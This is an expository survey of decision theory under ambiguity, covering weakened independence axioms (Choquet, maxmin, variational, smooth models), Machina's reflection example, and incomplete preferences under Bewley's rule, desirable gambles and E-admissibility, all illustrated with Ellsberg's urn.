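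In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, an act gives a lottery in each state. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) lists five axioms for an agent's ranking of acts. The ranking is complete and transitive. It is monotonic, so an act whose lottery is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. It also satisfies independence for statewise mixtures and an Archimedean condition, and the agent strictly prefers some act to another. A ranking meets these axioms if and only if it orders acts by expected utility, for some utility function and one probability distribution over states, called the prior. The prior is unique.

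The proof begins with constant acts, which give the same lottery in every state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to them and provides the utility function. By monotonicity, the ranking of any other act depends only on the expected utility of its lottery in each state, so we can write the act as a list of numbers, one per state. Independence makes the act's value linear in these numbers.

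An equal mixture of the bets on red, black and yellow from Ellsberg's urn pays 1/3 whatever the colour, so it is worth 1/3. By linearity, its value is also the average of the three bets' values, so those values sum to 1. None of them is negative, because no bet is worse than getting 0 for certain. The three values are therefore probabilities, and by linearity the value of every other act is its expectation under them.

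For a maxmin agent with the full credal set, the bets on red, black and yellow are worth 1/3, 0 and 0, which sum to only 1/3. Independence fails because the agent values the half-and-half mixture of black and yellow above either bet. The agent also strictly prefers red to black, but mixing each half and half with yellow reverses this preference, because the bet on yellow hedges black but not red. The mixture with red pays 1/2 on red or yellow and is worth 1/6, while the mixture with black pays 1/2 on black or yellow and is worth 1/3.

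According to Gilboa and Marinacci, a maxmin agent's credal set has a single member exactly when the agent is always indifferent between two equally good acts and their half-and-half mixture. So every maxmin agent with more than one distribution in its credal set has some pair of equally good acts, like black and yellow, whose half-and-half mixture it prefers to either act alone.

In *Revealed Invariant Preference*, Caradonna and Chambers (2024) treat independence and its weaker relatives as invariance axioms, each specifying a collection of transformations that must leave the agent's ranking unchanged. Full independence includes every transformation that mixes acts with a third act in some proportion. The weaker axioms drop those in which the third act could be a hedge, and they differ in how many they drop.

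### Comonotonic independence and Choquet expected utility

David Schmeidler proposed the first of these axioms in 1982 and published the theory in 1989. Two acts are comonotonic if no change of state makes one better and the other worse. The bets on black and yellow are not comonotonic, since one is better if the ball is black and the other if it is yellow. Comonotonic acts never move in opposite directions, so they cannot hedge each other in this way. Schmeidler's axiom, comonotonic independence, requires mixing two acts with a third to preserve their ranking only if all three are pairwise comonotonic.

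With the other four axioms unchanged, the agent's beliefs take the form of a capacity ν. This function assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never assigns a larger event less than a smaller one it contains. Unlike a probability, it need not be additive. Suppose ν is 1/3 for red, 0.1 for black, 0.1 for yellow and 2/3 for black-or-yellow. An act that pays 1 on black, 0.5 on yellow and 0 on red gives at least 0.5 on black or yellow, and a further 0.5 on black. Its Choquet expected utility adds up these layers:

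0.5 · ν(black or yellow) + 0.5 · ν(black) = 0.333 + 0.05 = 0.383.

The same number is an ordinary expected utility with probability 0.1 for black, 0.567 for yellow and 0.333 for red. These probabilities depend only on how the act ranks the states. For an act that pays most on yellow and least on red, the probabilities of black and yellow swap. So a Choquet agent maximises expected utility among all acts that rank the states in the same order, but may need a different prior for each order. *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle* (Wakker 1996) shows that the difference between those two principles is exactly what separates expected utility from rank-dependent models such as this one.

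A Choquet agent may like or dislike ambiguity. Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion says that if two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. It holds exactly when the capacity is convex, meaning that for any events E and F,

ν(E) + ν(F) ≤ ν(E or F) + ν(E and F).

The agent then follows the maxmin rule, and its credal set contains every distribution that gives each event a probability at least as high as the event's capacity. Belief functions are convex, so a maxmin agent whose beliefs take that form is also a Choquet agent.

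Not every credal set comes from a capacity, however. In an example of Gilboa and Marinacci's, the agent knows only that one state is at least twice as likely as another. Suppose an urn of red, black and yellow balls has at least twice as many black balls as yellow ones. An act that pays 2/3 on red, 1 on black and 0 on yellow then has an expected utility of at least 2/3, whatever the urn's exact composition. A capacity that assigns each event its lowest probability does not record the two-to-one ratio. It assigns 0 to black and 2/3 to red-or-black, so a Choquet agent with this capacity values the act at only 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 0 = 4/9.

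### Certainty independence and the maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem covers credal sets of every shape. Their certainty independence axiom requires that mixing two acts with a third preserve their ranking only when the third act is constant. A constant act adds the same utility in every state, so mixing with it cannot hedge. An agent satisfies certainty independence, uncertainty aversion and the Anscombe-Aumann axioms other than independence if and only if the agent follows the maxmin rule for a unique closed convex credal set.

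Certainty independence implies that rescaling all of an act's payoffs, or adding the same number to each, changes the act's value in the same way. Uncertainty aversion then implies that the value of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its parts' values. A function with both properties is the minimum of a family of linear functions. Monotonicity and the values of constant acts ensure that each of these linear functions is an expected utility under some probability distribution.

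Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, uses Ellsberg's urn to show where the agent still maximises expected utility. Suppose the agent's credal set lets the probability b of black run from 1/6 to 1/2. For every act that pays at least as much on black as on yellow, the worst case is b = 1/6, so the agent ranks these acts as a Bayesian with that prior would. It ranks acts that pay at least as much on yellow as on black as a Bayesian with b = 1/2 would. The agent departs from expected utility only when it compares or mixes acts from the two groups.

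### Weak certainty independence and variational preferences

Certainty independence requires that when we mix two acts with a constant act, their ranking depends neither on which constant act we use nor on how much weight it has. In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed weak certainty independence, which drops the requirement about weight. Gilboa and Marinacci explain why one might reject that requirement. An act mixed with a very large share of a constant act is itself almost constant, and an agent may mind ambiguity less when so little depends on it.

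With uncertainty aversion, and utilities that have no upper or no lower limit, the new axiom gives variational preferences:

V(f) = the lowest value, over all distributions P, of (expected utility of f under P) + c(P).

We can think of c(P) as the penalty an opponent incurs for making P the true distribution. If c is 0 on a credal set and infinite elsewhere, we get the maxmin rule back.

The table compares a sure utility of 0.2 with the bet on black for three agents. The maxmin agent is Siniscalchi's and considers every b between 1/6 and 1/2. The variational agent adds 1.5 · (b − 1/3)² to the expected utility for each b between 0 and 2/3, then takes the minimum. The third agent follows the smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005), assigning a probability to each possible distribution and averaging a function φ of the expected utilities. This agent thinks b is equally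 likely to be 0 or 2/3, and φ is the square root. To make its values comparable with the others', the table gives the sure utility it finds as good as each act.

| | Sure option | Black, maxmin | Black, variational | Black, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unmixed | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| mixed half and half with a sure 0 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| mixed half and half with a sure 1 | 0.6 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.656 |

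The maxmin agent prefers the sure option in every row, as certainty independence requires. For example, when the bet is mixed with a sure 1, it pays 1 on black and 0.5 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.5 + b/2, which is lowest at b = 1/6.

The variational agent prefers the sure option at full stakes and the bet at half stakes, so it violates certainty independence. It satisfies the weak version, because at half stakes it prefers the bet whether the constant is 0 or 1. The distribution that determines the value also changes with the stakes. At full stakes it has b = 0, but at half stakes an extreme distribution lowers expected utility by less, and the lowest total is at b = 1/6. So even among acts that rank the colours in the same order, this agent does not behave as if it had one prior.

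The smooth agent also violates weak certainty independence, because at half stakes it prefers the sure option if the constant is 0 and the bet if the constant is 1. It becomes less averse to ambiguity as it becomes better off. With this φ, its ranking does not depend on the weight when the constant is the worst outcome. In 2009, Alain Chateauneuf and José Faro used this independence from the weight to derive a rule that divides the expected utility under each distribution by the agent's confidence in that distribution and takes the lowest result. Rankings that fit both their rule and the variational one are maxmin.

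The multiplier preferences that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use in macroeconomics are a well-known special case of variational preferences. The agent has one reference distribution, and the penalty on any other is proportional to its relative entropy, a measure of how far it is from the reference. If the states are the three colours, the value of a bet depends only on its probability of winning under the reference distribution, and rises with it. A multiplier agent therefore cannot make Ellsberg's choices on the urn of 90 balls, for the same reason that a Bayesian cannot.

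### Independence for lotteries only

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues weakened the axiom further in 2011, requiring independence only among constant acts. If the agent is also uncertainty averse, V(f) is the lowest value, over distributions P, of G(expected utility of f under P, P), where G increases with the expected utility. This class contains all the uncertainty-averse rules above, including the smooth model with a concave φ. The axioms guarantee expected utility maximisation only for lotteries. For ambiguous acts, the agent still uses expected utilities under various distributions, but it can combine them in almost any cautious way.

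*Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) also assumes independence only for constant acts, and requires that replacing the lottery in one state with an equally good one leaves the act equally good. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) works out when observed choices between acts are compatible with monotonicity and uncertainty aversion, given an expected utility for lotteries. Any finite set of strict choices compatible with both conditions fits a continuous utility that satisfies uncertainty aversion. An experimenter can therefore test uncertainty aversion without assuming a particular decision rule.

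*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) distinguishes randomisation before the state is known from randomisation afterwards, and the agent ranks the two separately. The agent strictly prefers to randomise afterwards only when both of the acts being mixed are ambiguous. An axiom like certainty independence then applies to constant acts, and the usual hedging argument applies only to randomisation after the state is known.

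### Dropping uncertainty aversion

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) kept certainty independence and dropped uncertainty aversion. This gives their version of the alpha-maxmin rule, in which alpha can vary between acts. Choquet and maxmin agents are both special cases.

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019) prove in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity* that the same axioms are equivalent to a simpler formula. The agent has a collection of credal sets, and values an act by finding its lowest expected utility over each set and taking the highest of these. Frick et al. describe this as a game in which an optimistic part of the agent chooses the set and a pessimistic part chooses a distribution from it.

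For example, an alpha-maxmin agent with alpha = 0.7 may consider every composition of a ten-colour urn possible. It then has one credal set for each colour, containing every distribution that gives that colour a probability of at least 0.3. The best set for a bet on one colour is that colour's set, so the bet is worth 0.3.

We can also use the formula to see how far such an agent likes to hedge. Call a mixture of acts a complete hedge if it removes all uncertainty. Frick and colleagues prove that an agent likes complete hedges among any k acts exactly when any k of its credal sets have a distribution in common. Here any three sets do, because three probabilities of 0.3 sum to less than 1, but four sets do not. If we divide the colours into three groups, a bet on each group is worth 0.3, and mixing the three bets equally gives a certain 1/3, which the agent prefers. With four groups, each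 bet is still worth 0.3, but the mixture is worth only 0.25. So the agent is averse to ambiguity when the odds are moderate and seeks it when they are long, a pattern that experiments have found in people.

For every agent in this class, part of the ranking satisfies full independence. Ghirardato and his co-authors call f unambiguously preferred to g if f remains at least as good as g however we mix both with a third act. The maxmin agent with the full credal set unambiguously prefers black-or-yellow to red. It also prefers red to black, but not unambiguously, because mixing both with yellow reverses the preference. The unambiguous preferences are the part of the ranking that satisfies independence, and they are usually incomplete. They correspond to a unique credal set, with f unambiguously preferred to g exactly when every distribution in the set ranks f at least as high as g.

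That credal set need not be the one a theorist started with. Siniscalchi points out that, on Ellsberg's urn, an alpha-maxmin agent with alpha = 3/4 and b between 0 and 2/3 gives every act the same value as a maxmin agent with b between 1/6 and 1/2. We therefore cannot tell from choices between acts on this urn whether the agent has a wider credal set and is less pessimistic, or has a narrower one and is more pessimistic. The method of Ghirardato and his co-authors always gives the narrower set here, with alpha equal to 1.

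*Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (Hill 2021) separates them by letting the agent also bet on urns with known ranges. Suppose an urn holds 100 red or blue balls, at least 25 of each. If the agent finds a bet on some event as good as a bet on red, and a bet against the event as good as a bet on blue, it treats the event's probability as lying between 0.25 and 0.75. Its value for the urn bet then reveals alpha. Hill's theory uses both kinds of mixture, mixing acts state by state and known ranges as sets. Preferences over the known ranges satisfy independence, so the agent has a linear utility over them. Hill also assumes that if an agent prefers a known even chance both to a bet on an event and to a bet against it, then it does not prefer bets on a completely unknown urn to both of those bets.

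### Machina's reflection example

Machina (2009) argues in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms* that Choquet expected utility faces the same kind of problem that Ellsberg's bets posed for Savage's theory. In the reflection example, an urn holds 100 balls, of which 50 are marked 1 or 2 and the other 50 are marked 3 or 4, in unknown proportions within each half.

| Act | If 1 | If 2 | If 3 | If 4 |
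|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| B | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| D | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

D is A read from right to left, and C is B read from right to left. The agent's information about the numbers is symmetric in the same way, so an agent that prefers A to B should prefer D to C, and one that prefers B to A should prefer C to D.

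A Choquet agent cannot do either. Comonotonic independence implies tail-separability, under which changing a payoff that two acts share does not affect their ranking if it is the lowest payoff in both acts before and after the change. The same holds for the highest payoff. A and B both pay $0 on 4, and raising this to $4,000 leaves it the lowest payoff in both. The $4,000 that both acts pay on 1 is now also their lowest payoff, so we can lower it to $0. These changes turn A into C and B into D, so a Choquet agent that prefers A to B must prefer C to D. Given the symmetry, a Choquet agent must therefore be indifferent between A and B.

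More than 70% of subjects violated tail-separability in the experiment reported in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*. Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido show in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (2011) that Machina's examples also conflict with the maxmin rule, variational preferences, the alpha-maxmin rule and the smooth model.

For the maxmin rule, the conflict in the reflection example depends on which act people prefer. Let $8,000 have utility 1 and $4,000 utility u. For every composition of the urn,

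expected utility of A = u · (expected utility of B) + (1 − u) · (expected utility of C).

By symmetry the agent finds B and C equally good, so under the maxmin rule A is at least as good as B. The agent therefore cannot strictly prefer B to A, though that preference seems reasonable because B has a known 50% chance of paying exactly $4,000. It can strictly prefer A, for example when u = 1/2 and the credal set consists of the distributions in which the probabilities of 2 and 3 differ from 1/4 by at most 0.1 in total. A is then worth 0.45 and B 0.40. With the full credal set, all four acts are worth 0.25.

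Siniscalchi (2008), in *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*, defended vector expected utility, in which the agent adjusts an ordinary expected utility for an act's exposure to each source of ambiguity. B is exposed only to the unknown proportion of 3s and 4s, while A is exposed to both proportions but less to each, so the adjustments can differ. Pavlo Blavatskyy later found that Machina's examples count against this theory as well. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) trace the difficulty to the number of outcomes. Ellsberg's bets have only two outcomes, but when there are three, an agent may mind ambiguity between the top two less than ambiguity between the bottom two. Segal's theory, in which the agent does not reduce two-stage lotteries to one stage, can accommodate Machina's choices.

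Chen and Schonger's *Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion* reports three experiments on a different choice between two ambiguous acts with three outcomes. The middle outcome was the sure amount that the subject found as good as a particular lottery. The maxmin, rank-dependent, variational and smooth theories all predict indifference between the acts, and the results count against this prediction. Chen and Schonger show that independence is sufficient for indifference, and find that indifference was more common among subjects who chose consistently in Allais's problems, which test independence for known probabilities. The prediction may therefore fail partly because even the weakest of these theories retain independence for lotteries.

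In *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, Laeven and Stadje (2026) also drop that assumption. They mix the amounts that options pay instead of the probabilities. In place of certainty independence, they require the ranking of two options to stay the same when each is combined with a third option whose probabilities are known and whose payoffs rise and fall with theirs. Combining options by mixing gives a version of the maxmin rule, and combining them by addition gives a version of variational preferences. In both, the agent transforms known probabilities before averaging, so it can make Allais's choices as well as Ellsberg's. It still takes an ordinary expectation over states under each distribution it considers, but it no longer values a lottery by its expected utility.

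## Keeping independence and giving up a complete ranking

An agent with imprecise beliefs can also be represented by letting it leave some pairs of acts unranked, instead of by weakening independence. This approach keeps independence for statewise mixtures, and with it the sure-thing principle. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), which had circulated since 1986, developed it. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not.

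### Bewley's rule

Under Bewley's rule, one act is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the credal set. If some distributions favour the first act and others favour the second, the agent does not rank them. For Ellsberg's urn, where the probability b of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the rule gives these results:

| First act | Second act | Difference in expected utility | Ranking |
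|---|---|---|---|
| red | black | 1/3 − b | unranked |
| red or yellow | black or yellow | 1/3 − b | unranked |
| black | yellow | 2b − 2/3 | unranked |
| black or yellow | red | 1/3 | first is better |
| half-and-half mixture of black and yellow | red | 0 | equally good |

The first two rows have the same difference because changing the payoff on yellow from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts, whatever b is. The sure-thing principle therefore holds. Independence also holds, because if we mix the bet on red and the bet on black each half and half with the bet on yellow, the difference between them becomes (1/3 − b)/2, which has the same sign as 1/3 − b for every b. A maxmin agent reverses its preference after this mixing, but an agent that follows Bewley's rule leaves both pairs unranked.

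Leaving two acts unranked differs from being indifferent between them. The agent is indifferent between the mixture and red, so adding a bonus of 0.01 to the mixture's payoff in every state makes the agent prefer it to red. Adding the same bonus to the bet on black still leaves it unranked against yellow, because yellow is far better when b is 0. An agent that treated unranked acts as ties would be indifferent between yellow and black, and also between yellow and black with the bonus, even though it prefers black with the bonus to black alone.

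*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) proves that a ranking satisfies Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, with only completeness weakened, if and only if it follows Bewley's rule for some utility function and some closed convex credal set. Under the weakened axiom, the agent must still rank every pair of constant acts but may leave other pairs unranked. The credal set is unique, and it has a single member exactly when the ranking is complete.

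Bewley's version concerns strict preference, and requires the first act's expected utility to be strictly higher under every distribution. It also assumes that an agent strictly prefers an act that gives more utility in some state and no less in any other. These requirements are compatible only if every distribution in the credal set gives every state a positive probability. The full credal set for the urn fails this condition because it allows b to be 0, in which case a bet on red-or-black is no better than a bet on red. In the version of Gilboa and colleagues, red-or-black is at least as good as red and the reverse is false, but nobody could convince the agent that red-or-black is definitely better.

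The rule does not determine what the agent does when it must choose between unranked acts. Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, meaning that the agent keeps its current option, the status quo, unless it prefers an alternative. An agent that already holds a bet on red or a bet on black will not exchange it for the other. Bewley considers inertia consistent with rationality but not a consequence of it, and uses it to answer the objection that others could exploit an agent with unranked options through a series of trades.

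Inertia also explains why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. Two Bayesians who give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 should both want to bet on it at a price of 0.55. Two agents with imprecise beliefs will bet only if one agent's lowest probability for the event exceeds the other's highest.

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2024), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a stricter rule. In its simplest form, the agent prefers one act to another only if the first act's lowest expected utility exceeds the second's highest. Consider a bet on black and the same bet with a bonus of 0.1 in every state. Under Bewley's rule the agent prefers the bet with the bonus. Under the stricter rule it does not rank them, because the lowest value with the bonus is 0.1 and the highest value without it is 2/3. The comparison uses only the two ranges,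 so it ignores the fact that the same b determines both values. Echenique and colleagues intend the rule for people who cannot reason state by state, and prove that an agent following it always prefers an act that is better in every state only if the agent is a Bayesian. (Denœux and Shenoy's interval-valued utility leaves options unranked too, but compares the intervals end by end.)

### When values are imprecise too

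Bewley's agent knows how much it values each outcome and is unsure only about probabilities. If we also let it leave constant acts unranked, beliefs and values become harder to separate.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, consider two Bayesians who must decide together. The pair prefers one act to another when both members do. One example has two states and three prizes. Both members give the worst prize utility 0 and the best prize utility 1, but they disagree about the probability of state 1 and the value of the middle prize.

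| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of middle prize in state 1 | Utility of middle prize in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first Bayesian | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| second Bayesian | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| average of their expected utilities | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.231 |

The agent in the last row scores each act by the average of the two members' expected utilities, so it respects every preference that the two share. But it values the middle prize differently in the two states. In state 1, the prize contributes (0.1 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.4)/2 = 0.065 to an act's score, and dividing by the state's average probability of 0.2 gives a utility of 0.325. The same calculation for state 2 gives 0.231.

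Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if two Bayesians differ in both beliefs and values, and agree on the order of at least two prizes, no third agent with a single probability function and a single state-independent utility function can respect all the strict preferences they share. If the two differed only in their probabilities, an agent with their utility function and any weighted average of their probabilities would respect those preferences, which is why the credal set in Bewley's theorem is convex.

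Dropping completeness gives a set of expected utilities whose utility functions may depend on the state. Seidenfeld and colleagues derive such a set for a strict preference that is transitive and satisfies independence and a continuity condition. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) proves a simpler version for weak preferences with finitely many states and outcomes. Nau's set is closed and convex, and each member assigns a number v(s, c) to receiving outcome c in state s. One act is at least as good as another when its total across states is at least as high for every v in the set. States where two acts give the same outcome don't affect the comparison, so the sure-thing principle follows without a separate axiom.

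To separate beliefs from values, we need v(s, c) to be a probability p(s) multiplied by a utility u(c). Anscombe and Aumann obtained this with an axiom of state independence, which requires that if one lottery is at least as good as another given some event with positive lower probability, it is at least as good given any other event. This is enough for complete rankings, but Nau shows that for incomplete ones it guarantees only that the set contains at least one pair of a probability function and a state-independent utility function. Other members may have state-dependent utilities, which can affect the ranking.

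In Nau's example, an agent considers an act that yields the worst prize in state 1, the middle prize in state 2 and the best prize in state 3. The agent judges that each state has a probability of at least 0.1 and that the act is at least as good as an even chance of the best prize. It also makes two comparisons between mixtures that include the act. Every probability-utility pair that fits these judgements gives the act an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the axioms guarantee only 0.5. State independence has little effect here because the agent has compared hardly any lotteries given a single event.

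Nau therefore strengthens the axiom to also cover comparisons of lotteries that appear as parts of larger mixtures. Applying the stronger axiom once raises the guaranteed value to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly brings the value as close to 0.564 as we like. With this axiom, a set of probability-utility pairs, together with their averages, represents the ranking, and the pairs alone determine it. If the agent also ranks all constant acts, every pair has the same utility function, up to scale and origin, and the representation reduces to Bewley's rule.

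Even then, the separation between probability and utility is partly a convention. Nau points out that if the best prize were really worth twice as much to the agent in state 1, the agent would make the same choices as if it considered state 1 more probable.

### Desirable gambles

Peter Williams and Peter Walley developed a theory of imprecise probability that starts from single gambles instead of comparisons. A gamble pays an amount of utility, possibly negative, in each state, and the agent specifies which gambles it would accept. These are its desirable gambles. Zaffalon and Miranda (2017), in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles*, call the set of them coherent if it meets four conditions:

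- It contains every gamble that never loses and sometimes wins.
- It does not contain the gamble that always pays 0.
- If it contains a gamble, it contains every positive multiple of it.
- If it contains two gambles, it contains their sum.

An agent prefers act f to act g when the gamble f − g is desirable. On Ellsberg's urn, exchanging a bet on black for a bet on red is a gamble that pays 1 on red, −1 on black and 0 on yellow. An agent with the full credal set accepts neither this gamble nor its reverse. It accepts a gamble that pays −1 on red and 1 on black or yellow, because the gamble's expected utility is 1/3 for every probability b of black. The credal set also determines prices, so the agent would buy a bet on black only at a price below 0 and sell one only at a price above 2/3. Whether it trades at exactly 0 or 2/3 depends on the exact choice of desirable gambles.

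Zaffalon and Miranda prove that these sets are equivalent to incomplete preferences that are transitive and satisfy independence, provided there is a worst outcome. By independence, the agent's preference between two acts depends only on the difference between their chances of each prize in each state. An act's chances in each state sum to 1, so we can drop the worst prize without losing information. The remaining differences form a gamble that pays in several currencies, one for each of the other prizes. If winning and losing are the only outcomes, there is one currency, and we get an ordinary gamble.

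With several prizes, we can rescale the values of each v(s, c) in the representation to sum to 1 and treat v as a joint probability distribution over states and prizes. The state and the prize are independent under this distribution if v is a probability of the state times a utility of the prize, and correlated if the utility also depends on the state. Zaffalon and Miranda show that the traditional assumption of state independence is what theorists of imprecise probability call strong independence, in which a set of such product distributions represents the agent. This shows how strong the assumption is, and they propose weaker ones.

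A set of desirable gambles can also express preferences that no credal set can. Exchanging a bet on red for the half-and-half mixture of bets on black and yellow amounts to a gamble that pays −1 on red and 1/2 on black or yellow, so its expected utility is 0 for every b. Under Bewley's rule, the agent must be indifferent. An agent with a coherent set of desirable gambles may instead accept the exchange and refuse the reverse, to break the tie. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) gives this extra expressive power as one reason for taking desirability, not preference, as the basic notion of decision theory.

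### Rankings that no set of utilities represents

The same question arises for any mixture space. Is there a set of linear utilities such that x is at least as good as y exactly when every utility in the set assigns x at least as high a value as y? McCarthy and colleagues note that such a set exists only if the ranking satisfies independence and Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom.

An agent can easily violate continuity. Suppose it compares acts on the urn by their payoffs on red, and uses their payoffs on black only to break ties. It then prefers an act that pays a tiny amount ε on red, and nothing otherwise, to a bet on black. Any linear utility that agrees with this preference for every positive ε must assign an act that pays nothing at least as much utility as the bet on black, because the utility of the ε act approaches that of the act that pays nothing as ε shrinks to 0. But the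 agent strictly prefers the bet on black to nothing, so no set of linear utilities represents its ranking.

McCarthy and colleagues prove that independence and continuity guarantee a representation by linear utilities when the mixture space has countable dimension, as it does for acts with finitely many states and prizes. On every mixture space of uncountable dimension, some ranking satisfies both axioms but has no such representation.

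Their example builds on a construction by the mathematician Victor Klee. It involves bundles made from one special good and uncountably many ordinary ones. Each bundle contains non-zero amounts, positive or negative, of only finitely many goods. For any positive whole number k, the agent considers it an improvement to receive one unit of the special good together with 1/k² units of each of any k ordinary goods. Positive multiples and sums of these changes are also improvements. No other changes are, so receiving a unit of the special good alone is not an improvement.

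Any linear utility that respects all the improvements must give infinitely many ordinary goods values between −n and n for some number n, because there are uncountably many ordinary goods. If we choose k of these goods, the ordinary part of the improvement is worth at most k · n/k² = n/k. This bound shrinks to 0 as k grows, so the special good cannot have a negative value. Every such utility therefore ranks the special good alone at least as high as nothing, so no set of them can represent the agent's ranking.

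The argument fails for a countable list of ordinary goods. A utility could assign 2 to the first good, 4 to the second, 6 to the third and so on, and −1 to the special good. Any k ordinary goods are then worth at least k(k + 1) in total, so the ordinary part of each improvement is worth more than 1. Every improvement therefore raises utility, but the special good alone lowers it.

Bewley's rule avoids this problem even with infinitely many states. McCarthy and colleagues show that continuity and independence suffice if there is a countable list of ranked pairs such that the difference between the acts in any other ranked pair is at most a finite multiple of the difference in some pair on the list. If all acts yield between 0 and 1 and the ranking is monotonic, the list needs only one pair, a sure 1 and a sure 0, because no act can be better than another by more than the difference between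 these two.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

An incomplete ranking does not by itself determine which option an agent chooses from a menu. Suppose an agent with the full credal set can choose a bet on black, a bet on yellow or a sure 0.3.

| Probability of black | Black | Yellow | Sure option | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.3 | yellow |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.347 | 0.3 | yellow |
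| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3 | black and yellow |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.3 | black |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.3 | black |

An option is maximal if the agent does not strictly prefer any other option on the menu to it. All three options are maximal here. Black is worse than the sure 0.3 when b is below 0.3, and yellow is worse when b is above about 0.367, so neither bet beats the sure 0.3 under every distribution.

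The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, E-admissibility. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, call an option E-admissible if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest expected utility on the menu. The bets on black and yellow pass this test, but the sure 0.3 fails because, whatever b is, the better of the two bets has an expected utility of at least 1/3.

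Maximality and E-admissibility differ here because the menu leaves out the half-and-half mixture of black and yellow. That mixture is worth 1/3 for every b, so if the agent could also choose it, the sure 0.3 would no longer be maximal. For a closed convex credal set and a finite menu, an option fails to be E-admissible exactly when some mixture of the options beats it under every distribution in the set. The two tests therefore agree once all mixtures are on the menu. If the agent has no coin to toss, or can't commit to acting on the result, it is less obvious why the mixture should count against the sure 0.3.

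No pairwise ranking of options can generate E-admissible choices. If the menu contains only black and the sure 0.3, the sure option is E-admissible because it is best when b is below 0.3. It is also E-admissible when yellow is the only alternative. It is not E-admissible when both bets are available, although the agent prefers neither bet to it. De Bock and de Cooman interpret such a rejection as the judgement that at least one of the other options is better, without specifying which.

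Choices from whole menus also reveal more about beliefs than pairwise comparisons do. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, shows that such choices distinguish between any two different sets of probabilities. For example, suppose the agent learns that the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, so b is 0 or 2/3. Under Bewley's rule, one act is at least as good as another in exactly the same cases as when b could take any value from 0 to 2/3, because expected utility is linear in b. Now replace the sure 0.3 on the menu with a sure 0.4. If b can take any value from 0 to 2/3, the sure 0.4 is E-admissible, since it is best at b = 1/3. If b can only be 0 or 2/3, it is not E-admissible, because at each value one of the bets is better.

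Seidenfeld has also argued against maximality with a principle about irrelevant information. De Bock and de Cooman illustrate it with a doctor in Brussels who must choose between two treatments. If the weather at the South Pole is independent of the patient's condition, the doctor should never pay to let the weather there decide. In the urn example, the corresponding option is to pay 0.01 for a coin toss that selects either the bet on black or the bet on yellow. This option is worth about 0.323 for every b, so it is maximal on a menu with the two bets but not E-admissible.

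De Bock and de Cooman find that the principle has very strong consequences and could serve as an argument for E-admissibility. However, an agent that values hedging will not be persuaded by it. A maxmin agent has a good reason to pay 0.01 for the coin toss, since doing so raises its guaranteed expected utility from 0 to 0.323. The same agent chooses the sure 0.3 from the original menu, even though that option is not the best under any distribution.

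### Completing Bewley's rule with caution

Gilboa and colleagues connect the two rules by giving one agent two rankings. In the objective ranking, f is at least as good as g if the agent can convince others of this. In the subjective ranking, f is at least as good as g if nobody can convince the agent that choosing f over g is wrong. The objective ranking may be incomplete, but the subjective one must be complete because the agent eventually has to choose.

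They assume that the objective ranking satisfies the axioms for Bewley's rule, and that the subjective ranking is complete, transitive, monotonic and continuous and satisfies certainty independence. Two further axioms link the rankings:

- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if an act is not objectively at least as good as some constant act, the constant act is subjectively at least as good as it.

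These conditions hold if and only if a single credal set and a single utility function represent both rankings, the objective one by Bewley's rule and the subjective one by the maxmin rule. The theorem derives uncertainty aversion from caution instead of assuming it.

Comparing an act with a sure utility of k shows why. If k is no higher than the act's lowest expected utility, the act is objectively at least as good as the sure option, and so, by consistency, subjectively at least as good. If k is higher, the act's expected utility is below k under some distribution, so by caution the sure option is subjectively at least as good as the act. The agent must therefore value the act at exactly its lowest expected utility.

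Gilboa and colleagues themselves call the Caution axiom quite extreme. In their example, an act pays 1 in every state except one, where it pays slightly less than 0. Caution requires an agent that considers every distribution possible to choose a sure 0 over this act.

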